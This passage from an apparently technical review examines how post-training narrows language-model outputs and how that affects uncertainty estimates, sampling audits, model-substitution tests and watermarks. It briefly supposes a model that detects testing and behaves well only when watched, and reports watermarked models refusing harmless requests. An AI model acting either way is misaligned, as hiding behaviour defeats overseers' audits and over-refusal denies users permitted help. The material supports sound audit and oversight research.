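Wang and colleagues tested versions of the commercial models ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral on three sets of difficult questions, including Humanity's Last Exam. In most combinations of model and question set, agreement among a separate set of samples had a lower calibration error than stated confidence. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result of the previous study because the two studies measure different things. A model may overstate its confidence on every question and still be more confident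 when it is right, which gives a good AUROC and a bad calibration error. Neither study includes base versions of its models, so neither can show how agreement worked before post-training.

Stated confidence can also fail badly. In Liu's tests on TruthfulQA, a model prompted to judge its own answers labeled 90% of them true, although only 42% were correct. The AUROC was 0.427, worse than guessing. Yu and colleagues found that a Llama model trained specifically to state its confidence gave different numbers for responses with the same answer. Even for one fixed response, several confidence levels were likely.

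### Rewarding agreement only among right answers

Ordinary RLVR gives every wrong answer the same reward of zero, whether the wrong answers agree or not. A model can therefore learn to repeat one mistake at no cost. Yu and colleagues change the reward so that it does have a cost. For each question they sample eight answers. If $Q$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat p$ is the share of the other samples that agree with it, the answer earns an additional

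$$Q\hat p+(1-Q)(1-\hat p).$$

This reward is higher for correct answers that agree with the model's other answers and for wrong answers that differ from them. In the 6/3/1 example, where six of ten answers correctly give 1873, each of the six agrees with five of the other nine and earns 0.56. Each of the three that give 1864 earns 0.78, and the lone 1871 earns 1. By itself, the reward would favour the rarest wrong answer, and when Yu and colleagues trained a model on it alone, accuracy fell to about 3%. They therefore add it to the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer, so that 1873 earns the most, and increase the added reward's weight as training progresses.

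The table compares the three instruct models before and after this training, with semantic entropy as the score and averages over four datasets.

| Model | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 10.8% | 0.747 | 0.834 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9% | 11.1% | 0.788 | 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 13.0% | 0.743 | 0.805 |

The gains also appeared on the three datasets outside the training data. Average accuracy was within two points of RLVR with the correctness reward alone, although the Llama model's improvement on HotpotQA was about a third smaller than with RLVR. With eight answers per question, the trained model had a higher AUROC on HotpotQA than the original model had with 32.

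These results show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage the check, at least for short answers that a judge can mark as right or wrong. But the method has trouble with the same questions that semantic entropy misses, because its training algorithm learns from differences in reward among the eight answers to a question. If all eight are 1871, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question.

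## Auditing a model by drawing many outputs

A sampling audit uses many outputs to estimate how often a behaviour will occur in use. It doesn't need those outputs to vary, so post-training affects it less directly than it affects a watermark or semantic entropy. The effect comes from making some behaviours rare and changing which prompts lead to them.

### How many draws a clean result takes

If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of outputs, $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, so

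$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 20$ is nearly 3 and $-\ln(1-p)$ is close to $p$ when $p$ is small. A behaviour that appears in 1 output in 100 takes about 300 draws to find. If training cuts the rate to 1 in 10,000, finding it takes about 30,000 draws. By the same rule, if none of $n$ draws shows the behaviour, the auditor can rule out only rates above $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

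Estimating the rate takes more draws than catching one case. The relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so an error of 20% requires 25 cases, or 250,000 draws at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Rarer cases also leave more false alarms to check. If an automated grader wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand, 300 draws at a rate of 1 in 100 contain about three real cases and probably no false alarms. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it takes 30,000 draws to get about three real cases, and someone has to read them along with about 30 false alarms.

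*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployments that handle billions a day. If a behaviour never appears in 3,000 sampled outputs, its true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which is a million occurrences a day at a billion daily requests. To show that the behaviour will occur less than once a day on average, an auditor would need three billion outputs without it, or three times the day's traffic.

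### One audit result, three explanations

In a hypothetical example, a behaviour appears in 1% of a model's replies to every kind of prompt, and the developer trains against it. An auditor then samples 30,000 replies to a fixed set of test prompts and finds the behaviour in only 3. The test prompts cover subjects that make up half of all requests. The table shows three possible explanations for this result.

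| Effect of training | Replies to the test prompts | Other replies | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour became rarer everywhere | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| It moved to subjects outside the test | 0.01% | 2% on those subjects | 1% |
| It disappeared only for the tested wordings | 0.01% | 1%, including on slight rewordings | 1% |

The audit result is the same in every row, but only a fall across all prompts is clearly a gain in safety. With another 30,000 replies to the same test prompts, the auditor could measure the 0.01% more precisely but still couldn't tell which row is true.

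Training can have both broad and narrow effects in one experiment. When Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of a cultural difference, the preference carried over to questions about work and family, two subjects they had excluded from the training data. But at some points in training, models that no longer picked the opposing answer from a multiple-choice list could still argue for it in their own words when told to, though they lost this ability with more training. An auditor who used only multiple-choice questions at those points would have wrongly concluded that the models could no longer take that side. The experiment tested cultural preferences rather than dangerous behaviour, so it shows only that an audit's result can depend on the format of its questions.

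In an extreme case, a model might look for signs of testing and behave well only when it finds them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest auditing for this with a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some probability to anything the model might meet in use. The inputs that matter could then be extremely improbable, which makes the problem of rare events worse.

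### More prompts or more draws from each

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the behaviour in a reply to prompt $x$. An auditor who picks $m$ prompts at random from real traffic and draws $k$ replies to each will miss the behaviour with probability

$$\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[(1-p(x))^k\bigr]\Bigr)^m.$$

For a fixed total of $mk$ draws, the chance of missing the behaviour is smallest with one reply per prompt ($k=1$), because the average of a $k$th power is never below the $k$th power of the average. If 1% of prompts always trigger the behaviour and the rest never do, 300 replies to one prompt have a 1% chance of revealing it, while one reply to each of 300 prompts has a 95% chance. If every prompt triggers it 1% of the time, both plans have a 95% chance.

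The same holds for estimating the rate. If $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between prompts, the $mk$ draws are worth only

$$\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 30 prompts and 100 replies to each, the auditor has 3,000 effective draws if $\rho=0$, 275 if $\rho=0.1$, 59 if $\rho=0.5$ and 30 if $\rho=1$.

This is probably where lower entropy matters most to an audit. When a model's replies to a prompt hardly vary, most of the remaining variation is between prompts, so $\rho$ is high and repeated draws from the same prompt add almost no information. Karouzos and colleagues found that 16 answers to a school mathematics problem from the post-trained Olmo 3 models amounted to about 1.3 distinct ones. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, each doubling of the number of attempts added fewer than one new solution per problem on average. Both studies counted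 kinds of answer rather than unwanted behaviours, so neither provides a value of $\rho$ for an audit.

Varied prompts must resemble what users send, or the measured rate won't apply to real use. Auditors often have a language model write them. Jones and colleagues, for example, had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 queries from a single instruction. If post-training has narrowed the outputs of the model writing the prompts, many prompts may be near-duplicates, and the auditor will have fewer independent prompts than the total. Asking the model for variety may help.

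### Estimating behaviour too rare to see

Some methods estimate how often a behaviour occurs without having to observe it. Wu and Hilton developed theirs on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, that always chose the most likely next token. The only randomness was in the inputs, which were strings of random tokens, such as capital letters and punctuation after "She screamed:". The methods estimated how often such an input would lead to a particular next token. Wu and Hilton picked tokens with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they established by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to produce a typical target even once.

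Their most accurate methods used importance sampling. The auditor draws inputs from an altered distribution $q$, in which triggering inputs are common, and corrects for the change by weighting each one:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{behaviour}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{behaviour}]\right].$$

If the altered distribution makes triggering inputs 10,000 times as likely, three cases in 3,000 draws imply a true rate of one in ten million. But the auditor must be able to find triggering inputs, which is not always possible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, though the probability of that hash is easy to work out by treating the hash as random.

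They therefore also tried a method that needs no trigger. It records the model's internal activations on $n$ inputs, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The method then counts how many of these would produce the target token. It beat ordinary sampling but was less accurate than importance sampling, partly because uncorrelated parts needn't be independent.

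Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often produced no trigger and gave an estimate of zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. They also point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates before scoring them, which a real auditor couldn't do. Their own method splits a rare event into stages that are common enough to measure. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method scored better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted for much more, recombination could score better because it tended to overestimate.

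These models were deterministic, so the experiments show that rare-event estimation doesn't depend on random outputs. However, the models were tiny and the behaviour was always a single token, whereas the behaviour that worries auditors usually takes a long reply or a series of actions.

Jones and colleagues, working with full-sized models, used a small test to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger deployment. A query's elicitation probability, $p$, is the chance that it produces the behaviour. They transform the ten highest values in the test into $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$ and fit a straight line between $\psi$ and the logarithm of the number of queries. The line implies that $-\ln p$ for the worst query falls as a power of the number of queries. If the highest elicitation probability were $10^{-8}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ among 10,000, it would be about $10^{-2}$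 among a million.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. Forecasts for 90,000 queries from a test of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time. Across all test sizes the figure was 72%, and the forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. They also forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ replies, one to each query, shows the behaviour:

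$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The chance of at least one success could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed. The forecasts covered up to about a thousand times as many queries as the test, but the test queries always came from the same source as the deployment queries, so the forecasts can't be used to detect a behaviour that has moved to other prompts.

Most of these results relied on the model's token probabilities, which let a developer read a probability of $10^{-8}$ as easily as one of 10%. If training lowers a probability from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-12}$, the developer can still measure it and fit the line. An outsider who draws 100 replies per query sees no instances of the behaviour in either case, and so has no data to fit. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew 100 or 500 replies per query instead, and the forecasts were still accurate.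 But they needed 500 for any substance where fewer than ten queries had produced the behaviour at least once in 100 replies. The method could therefore fail for an outsider if the model is strongly narrowed, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Success in k attempts

Capability tests use the same arithmetic to look for something the auditor wants to find. The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which is $1-(1-P)^k$ for a problem that the model solves with probability $P$ on each attempt. Testers average this score over many problems, so which of two models scores higher can depend on $k$. A model that solves each problem on 5% of attempts has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 of 99%. A model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 60% on both.

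Researchers draw many outputs from a model to test whether reinforcement learning taught it anything new. According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), base models already contained all the reasoning paths of models trained with verifiable rewards. With enough attempts, the base models also solved some problems that the trained ones no longer could. Karouzos and colleagues' results on GSM8K are consistent with the first finding. With one attempt, the Olmo 3 base model answered 56% of the questions correctly and the Think model 93%, but with 16 attempts every version reached 94% to 97%.

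*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the standard training method keeps a model from solving problems its base version could not. That method reinforces only solutions the model happens to produce, so the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. The paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the order of the problems, can overcome this limit. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes whether training can take a model beyond its base version as a question that is still open.

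A high pass@k at large $k$ is also weaker evidence of ability than it looks. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, a model that guesses at random has a 63% chance of getting it right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Because pass@k rises with accuracy, d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that it can go up while a model's correct solutions become less varied.

For an audit of dangerous capabilities, the right number of attempts, $k$, depends on who might misuse the model. Someone who can easily check each attempt, for example by running attack code, can use a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, but someone who can't tell a working recipe from a broken one is limited to something like pass@1. Post-training that raises pass@1 makes the capability easier to find in a few attempts. But if training has narrowed what the model attempts, even a thousand failures don't show that the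 underlying ability is gone, since a little further training might bring it back.

### Checking which model is being served

An audit applies only to the model the auditor sampled. A company that runs the model for customers might later replace it with a cheaper version, so researchers have developed tests that compare new outputs with reference ones. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. They conclude that the models differ if replies from the same source match at noticeably more positions than replies from different sources do.

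With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against altered versions of five instruction-tuned models. The alterations included lower numerical precision and a red-green watermark. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's service failed every test and seemed to give less varied text than the original. When it was asked to continue a passage about a book of film interviews, all three printed replies named the same publisher and year, while replies from the original weights did not all give the same ones.

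The test therefore works on post-trained models, but its power varied widely. It always detected 4-bit precision in Llama 3.1 8B, but detected it only 12% of the time in Gemma 2 9B, against a false positive rate of 6%. Low entropy in Gemma's outputs may explain this, since Fernandez and colleagues found that the next generation of Gemma models had too little entropy for a strong watermark. Lower precision may also change Gemma less than it changes Llama.

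Theory supports a link between entropy and power for small changes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, work out how much one draw of the first token reveals about a slight change in a model's weights. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ at temperature $t$, their formula is proportional to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{t^2}.$$

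At a temperature of 1, detecting the same shift in the logits takes about five times as many draws when the model splits 95/5 between two tokens as when it splits evenly, and 250 times as many when it splits 99.9/0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes nearly impossible to detect if one token leads, because the model always writes that token. If two tokens tie exactly, even a tiny change breaks the tie, and the model switches from writing either token to writing only one.

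To find such ties, they send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get different answers. In nine instruction-tuned models, between 0.5% and 6% of prompts qualified. Drawing three outputs from each of five such prompts detected changes with an AUROC of 0.90, and a year of hourly checks cost $2.20. The best earlier method that also needed only the text reached 0.61 at about the same cost. They also found that ten draws from each of five prompts worked better than fifty from one. When they monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days, eight changed, and one provider's public changelog confirmed one of the changes.

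Post-training evidently leaves enough near-ties for an auditor who can search for them. But the search requires setting the temperature, which users of GPT-6 Astra can't do. It also failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because they never showed the first token.

Replacing only some of the replies is harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a dishonest provider that sends a fraction of requests to another model. Its test, as *DiFR* (2025) describes it, ranks each reply from the service against about 100 from a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. But honest providers also alter the text by changing the temperature or adding their own instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, set the thresholds for this test and Gao and colleagues'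 test high enough to allow for such differences. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected a service that replaced 10% of its replies.

*API-TAIL*'s own method compares how unlikely each reply is under the claimed model with how unlikely that model's own replies would be on average. It fits one temperature to the whole batch, which accounts for most of the differences that arise without any replacement, and then counts the replies that are still unusual. When 10% of the replies came from a substitute model, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 7% for each of 26 honest services. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one such setting it never detected the replacement.

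A narrow model may make this kind of test easier. If the claimed model gives one token a probability of 99.9%, the expected surprise is only 0.008 nats. If a substitute writes a token to which the claimed model gives a probability of 0.1%, the surprise is 6.9 nats. Low entropy therefore hides small changes to a model but can expose a different model that consistently uses other words. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses instead of the text it writes. There are far fewer tools than possible sentences, so choices repeat often enough to compare directly.

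### Is a consistent model easier to audit?

Common behaviours are generally easier to audit when a model's outputs are narrower. To measure a rate of about 50% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, an auditor needs roughly 10,000 independent draws. At a rate of 1% or 99%, about 400 are enough. If each prompt always gets the same reply, one draw per prompt is enough, so 3,000 draws can cover 3,000 prompts instead of 30 prompts with 100 draws each. A fault that appears every time is also easier to reproduce and fix than one that appears once in a thousand attempts.

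The auditor gets this benefit only by using the saved draws on new prompts. If a model is perfectly consistent, rerunning a fixed list of 30 test prompts adds no information. A more random model might by chance show a behaviour on those 30 prompts that the consistent model shows only on others.

No study covered here measures which effect is larger. Jones and colleagues tested two models together with their base versions, but their main results pool all four. Gao and colleagues, Chauvin and colleagues and *API-TAIL* compared post-trained models with altered or substituted ones, not with their own base models. The claim that post-training weakens audits therefore rests on the $3/p$ rule and on measurements of narrowing made for other purposes. Researchers could test the claim directly by planting a behaviour at the same overall rate in a base model and its post-trained version, giving auditors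 the same number of draws from each, and counting how often they miss it in each.

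## Restoring diversity, strengthening watermarks and what each costs

The simplest way to make a model's outputs more random is to raise the temperature, which can make a watermark much easier to detect. Suppose every token is a 95/5 choice between two acceptable words. A temperature of 2 changes the split to roughly 81/19 and raises the entropy per token from 0.29 to 0.69 bits. The average text marked with the Gumbel scheme then reaches a detection score of four standard deviations after about 120 tokens instead of 610.

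Raising the temperature adds entropy to each token choice. Much of this changes only the wording, because a reply usually contains many word choices for each choice that settles its meaning. If a model gives a wrong year with 99.9% probability, a temperature of 2 lowers this only to about 97%. Ten samples will still all give the wrong year about 73% of the time, and when they do, an uncertainty score based on their agreement will miss the error.

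Raising the temperature in an audit changes the rate the auditor wants to measure. An auditor who has the model's probabilities can correct for this with importance sampling, but in long replies the weights vary so much that a few samples dominate the estimate.

### Why higher temperatures produce nonsense

A vocabulary contains far more unsuitable tokens than suitable ones. Suppose one token has a probability of 97.9%, ten good alternatives have 0.2% each, and 100,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1%.

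| Temperature | Leading token | Ten good alternatives | Unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.9% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 61% | 10% | 29% |
| 2 | 9% | 4% | 87% |

As the temperature rises, the good alternatives gain probability at first, then lose it to the unsuitable tokens. Even at a temperature of 1.2, a 100-token reply with such a choice at every step has only a 13% chance of avoiding all the unsuitable tokens. Truncation doesn't reliably help. With a top-p of 0.9, the model would keep only the leading token at 1.2, while at 1.5 it would keep all ten alternatives along with about 65,000 unsuitable tokens. A top-k of 11 would keep only the leading token and the ten good alternatives here, but the right number changes from one token to the next.

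Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found a similar pattern across 14 language models. They tested cutoff rules on tasks with a known set of valid answers, such as naming a random US state. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a cutoff given only the number of valid tokens at each step produced valid answers spread evenly over the states. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens first, and the ordinary rules failed because they put the cutoff in the wrong place.

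On open-ended requests, the ranking mixed valid and invalid tokens far down the list. A filter that admitted only valid tokens for the first two steps gave a diversity score of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 for temperature alone.

They also prove that the loss compounds with length. Suppose a text consists of ten choices. At each one, only the two top-ranked tokens are valid, and every token is a tenth as likely as the one ranked above it. Each choice has a 1% chance of producing an invalid token, so about 90% of texts are valid. But because the first valid token is ten times as likely as the second, the 1,024 possible valid texts are only as varied as 21 equally likely ones.

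Raising the temperature until a model's entropy matches that of its training data doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that an OLMo model reached this match at a temperature of about 1.9. But its text then fell outside the range of the training text more often, and a separate language model assigned that text lower probabilities.

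### Asking for several answers at once

The method in *Verbalized Sampling* needs no access to the sampling settings. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. A narrowed model asked for one joke gives its most typical one, but when asked for five it gives its most typical list, which has to contain different jokes.

In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. When asked to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times out of 100. With the new prompt, it gave that answer 5 times and named 20 states in all. Factual accuracy didn't fall, but quality sometimes did. The average quality score for stories fell from 59.3 to 56.5, and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 50.1 to 43.4.

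Much of the gain comes from asking for a list rather than from asking for probabilities. On questions with many right answers, ordinary prompting covered 10% of them, a plain list 64% and a list with probabilities 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little difference. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid answers when asked for all of them and 87% when also asked for probabilities. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92% and 94%. The probabilities seem to matter more for stories, where a plain list produced only about 60% of the gain.

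A varied list isn't necessarily random. If a model always writes the same twenty states in the same order, the list has no entropy, so a watermark has no choices to influence. The method could also distort an uncertainty score. Five candidate answers to a factual question will differ because the user asked for different ones, even if the model is certain which one is right. The stated probabilities might reveal that certainty, but they can be wrong in the same ways as other stated confidence.

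An auditor could use the method to write more varied test prompts, and there is indirect evidence that this would work. After training on 1,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4.1 had written with the method, Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.7% on three mathematics tests, compared with 26.1% after training on problems requested one at a time. But the auditor couldn't use the method to measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because users rarely ask for five answers with probabilities.

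### Changing the penalty in preference training

A developer can also try to prevent the narrowing during training. Slocum and colleagues, who blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity, divide it into its two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})-H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

The first part, the cross-entropy, is low when the new model's responses are likely under the reference model. The second is the new model's own entropy. Ordinary preference training gives both the same weight, $\beta$. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy a separate weight, $\alpha$, and maximises

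$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The developer can then reward randomness more without tying the model more closely to the reference. The new optimum is the ordinary one with every response's probability raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and then rescaled. This is like setting a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$ over whole responses instead of single tokens. This global temperature keeps responses in the same order of likelihood, whereas ordinary temperature can change the order and make a garbled reply more likely than a good one. Rescaling would require a sum over every possible response, so the developer has to build the change in through training.

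In the earlier three-question example, ordinary training at $\beta=0.1$ gave the preferred answers probabilities of 88%, 98.3% and 99.98%. With $\alpha=0.5$ they would be 60%, 69% and 84%, far enough apart to begin to distinguish with ten samples. At $\alpha=1$ the model would reproduce the raters' proportions of 55%, 60% and 70% exactly, provided the reference model gave both answers to each question equal probability.

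Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral 7B models. It gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine combinations of three diversity measures and three quality measures. In six of them, it also beat DPO with top-p, top-k and a third truncation rule. With ordinary temperature set to 1.4, the DPO model wrote that a doctor "felded her sibling's warm hand" and then produced fragments of computer code. The quality of Soft Preference Learning's output eventually declined, but the output never became mostly nonsense, even at a global temperature of 11.

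Restoring diversity hurts performance when a model gets only one attempt or when the problem is easy. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, but Soft Preference Learning beat it by 10% on the hardest group of school problems, with 128 attempts at each.

On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the DPO model was less well calibrated than the fine-tuned model it started from. Models trained with Soft Preference Learning at higher global temperatures were better calibrated than both, with accuracy similar to DPO's. The test measured confidence from the probabilities of the letters A to D, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty estimated from repeated free-form answers would be higher when the model is wrong. An ordinary temperature adjustment also works well for calibrating single-letter answers.

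### Training a model to play different roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) takes another approach, called MoDA. During training, the model answers each prompt six times under instructions such as "You are role 3". A reward model scores each answer, and an answer that passes a quality threshold earns a bonus for being far in meaning from the most similar of the other five. The threshold depends on how well the original model did on the same prompt, so the model can't earn the bonus with strange or irrelevant text. When the user leaves out the role, the model gives a single ordinary answer.

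With reasoning switched off, MoDA raised Qwen3-8B's average diversity score on four creative and scientific tasks from 0.16 to 0.42, compared with 0.27 for DivPO, an earlier method that also rewards variety. MoDA also raised average accuracy on seven general tests from 62.9% to 73.2%. With reasoning on, diversity rose even more, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90.3% to 83.9%. When the model had to propose a new scientific paper based on earlier ones, MoDA barely increased diversity, whether reasoning was on or off. *PRISM* (2026) describes a related method that lets users control diversity and preserves it during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

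A watermark on the words may gain little from roles because, as with hidden reasoning, it can use only the variety that remains, here within each role. The diversity bonus compares answers from different roles, so it does little directly to encourage variety within one role. If each of six roles had one fixed reply, the answers would look diverse to a user, but the watermark would have no variation to use.

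### Variety that tracks doubt and variety that doesn't

A watermark can use any random choice among words, whatever its source, but an uncertainty score needs answers to vary more on the questions a model gets wrong. Suppose a model always repeats its right answers but gives its most common wrong answer only 70% of the time. A check that flags any disagreement among ten samples catches 97% of the errors and raises no false alarms. If 10% of all answers are then replaced with random ones, the check catches 99% of the errors but also flags 65% of the right answers.

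Adding random variety doesn't help the score detect repeated errors either. If the model always gives the same answer to a question, right or wrong, and the developer adds the same noise to every question, the answers vary as much on questions it gets right as on those it gets wrong, so the AUROC stays at 0.5. The calibration rewards of Yu and colleagues avoid this because they favour agreement only among right answers.

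Researchers have tested few of these methods on watermarks, uncertainty estimates or sampling audits. Several watermark studies varied the temperature, and Slocum and colleagues measured calibration for Soft Preference Learning. Nobody appears to have tested Soft Preference Learning, MoDA or the list prompt on watermark detection, or to have tested MoDA or the list prompt on an uncertainty score. Studies introducing these methods mostly measured diversity, quality and accuracy. Those results make a stronger watermark plausible for Soft Preference Learning, which rewards entropy directly, but provide little evidence about the other two.

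A company that needs better detection now could instead combine its watermark with a classifier, as Bahri and Wieting did, without changing the diversity of the model's outputs.

### When the watermark removes the variation

Even a model with plenty of entropy can give the same answer every time if its watermark uses all of that entropy. Under one key, repeated replies can differ only through the entropy the watermark leaves unused, so a stronger watermark signal leaves less variation.

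The Gumbel scheme leaves no diversity among replies to the same prompt. The end of the prompt determines the random numbers for the first token, so the same prompt always gets the same first token. That token helps determine the next random numbers, and so on to the end of the reply. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GumbelSoft*, sent each of 20 prompts to a watermarked Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times and got the same reply to a given prompt every time. Because the replies are identical, semantic entropy would be zero for every question.

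An auditor who drew three thousand responses to a prompt under one fixed key would also learn no more than from a single draw, so the chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand response would fall from 95% to 0.1%.

Fu and colleagues tested three ways to bring back some variation. The model can ignore the key at randomly chosen tokens. It can also shift the list of random numbers by a random number of places, so the detector has to try every possible shift. The third method, GumbelSoft, modifies the Gumbel scheme, which is equivalent to adding a keyed random number to each token's logit and choosing the token with the highest total. GumbelSoft instead divides the totals by a number $\tau$ and samples from their softmax, so a token with a high total is usually, but not always, chosen.

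The table shows results for 100-token replies. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of repeated replies overlaps, and is 1 when the replies are identical. AUROC here measures how well watermarked text can be told apart from unmarked text.

| Method | Self-BLEU | AUROC | Miss rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gumbel scheme | 1.000 | 0.905 | 57% |
| Ignoring the key at 40% of tokens | 0.676 | 0.816 | 81% |
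| Shifting by up to 200 places | 0.689 | 0.644 | 90% |
| GumbelSoft, $\tau=0.5$ | 0.680 | 0.912 | 57% |

GumbelSoft restores variety, but it also makes the text more random, so it isn't distortion-free. Sampling from the softmax is equivalent to adding fresh random noise, scaled by $\tau$, to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. The keyed noise and the fresh noise together exceed the noise in the original scheme, which has roughly the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.12. GumbelSoft's text was slightly less predictable to a larger model, with an effective 2.2 choices per token instead of 2.0.

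GumbelSoft also helps an uncertainty score less than the overlap in wording suggests. Suppose an answer depends on one even choice between two tokens. Ten unwatermarked samples would all agree 0.2% of the time. Under GumbelSoft with $\tau=0.5$ and a fixed key, they would all agree about 43% of the time, because the key biases every sample towards the same token. If the model instead ignored the key at 40% of tokens, they would all agree about 11% of the time. Ignoring the key this way weakens detection more than GumbelSoft does but distorts the uncertainty score less, even though the two methods produce nearly the same Self-BLEU.

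Another option is to choose one of many keys at random for each request. The detector must then try every key, which gives unmarked text more chances to match by accident. With 1,000 keys, the detector must raise its threshold from 4 to about 5.4 standard deviations to keep the same false positive rate, which requires about 80% more text. The entropy budget in OpenAI's textGrain instead trades off variation against detectability within each token. Tournament sampling also leaves some variation because it draws its candidates at random.

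All the miss rates in the table are high, probably because the chat model's output had so little entropy. When the base version of Llama 2 7B continued web pages, the ordinary Gumbel scheme missed almost none of the watermarked texts at the same length and false positive rate. The two tests used different tasks as well as different models, so post-training may account for only part of the difference.

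### Watermarks that change how a model behaves

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) tested the red-green list and the Gumbel scheme on four aligned models with up to 8 billion parameters. Both watermarks lowered every model's truthfulness on TruthfulQA, and the red-green list lowered it more. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B gave more unsafe replies. For Qwen2 7B, the increases were 1.2% under the red-green list and 3.9% under the Gumbel scheme, though it also refused fewer harmless requests. Phi-3-Mini seemed safer, but only because it refused far more harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process. These refusals rose by 14.2% and 43.5% respectively under the two schemes.

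The red-green result occurs because the lists ignore meaning. A word that begins a refusal may be red while one that begins a harmful answer is green.

The Gumbel result is more surprising, since the scheme preserves every reply's probability on average over keys. Verma and colleagues point out that it still restricts the randomness of any particular reply. Shared random numbers may explain why the effects don't cancel out across prompts. Chat software usually puts the same marker before every reply, so a seed based on only the last few tokens can give every prompt the same random numbers for its first word. Suppose a model would refuse each of a thousand harmless requests with a probability of 30%, and the first word determines whether it refuses. It would then refuse either all thousand or none, depending on the key. If this explanation is right, an auditor who draws one reply to each of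 many prompts could still badly misestimate the refusal rate.

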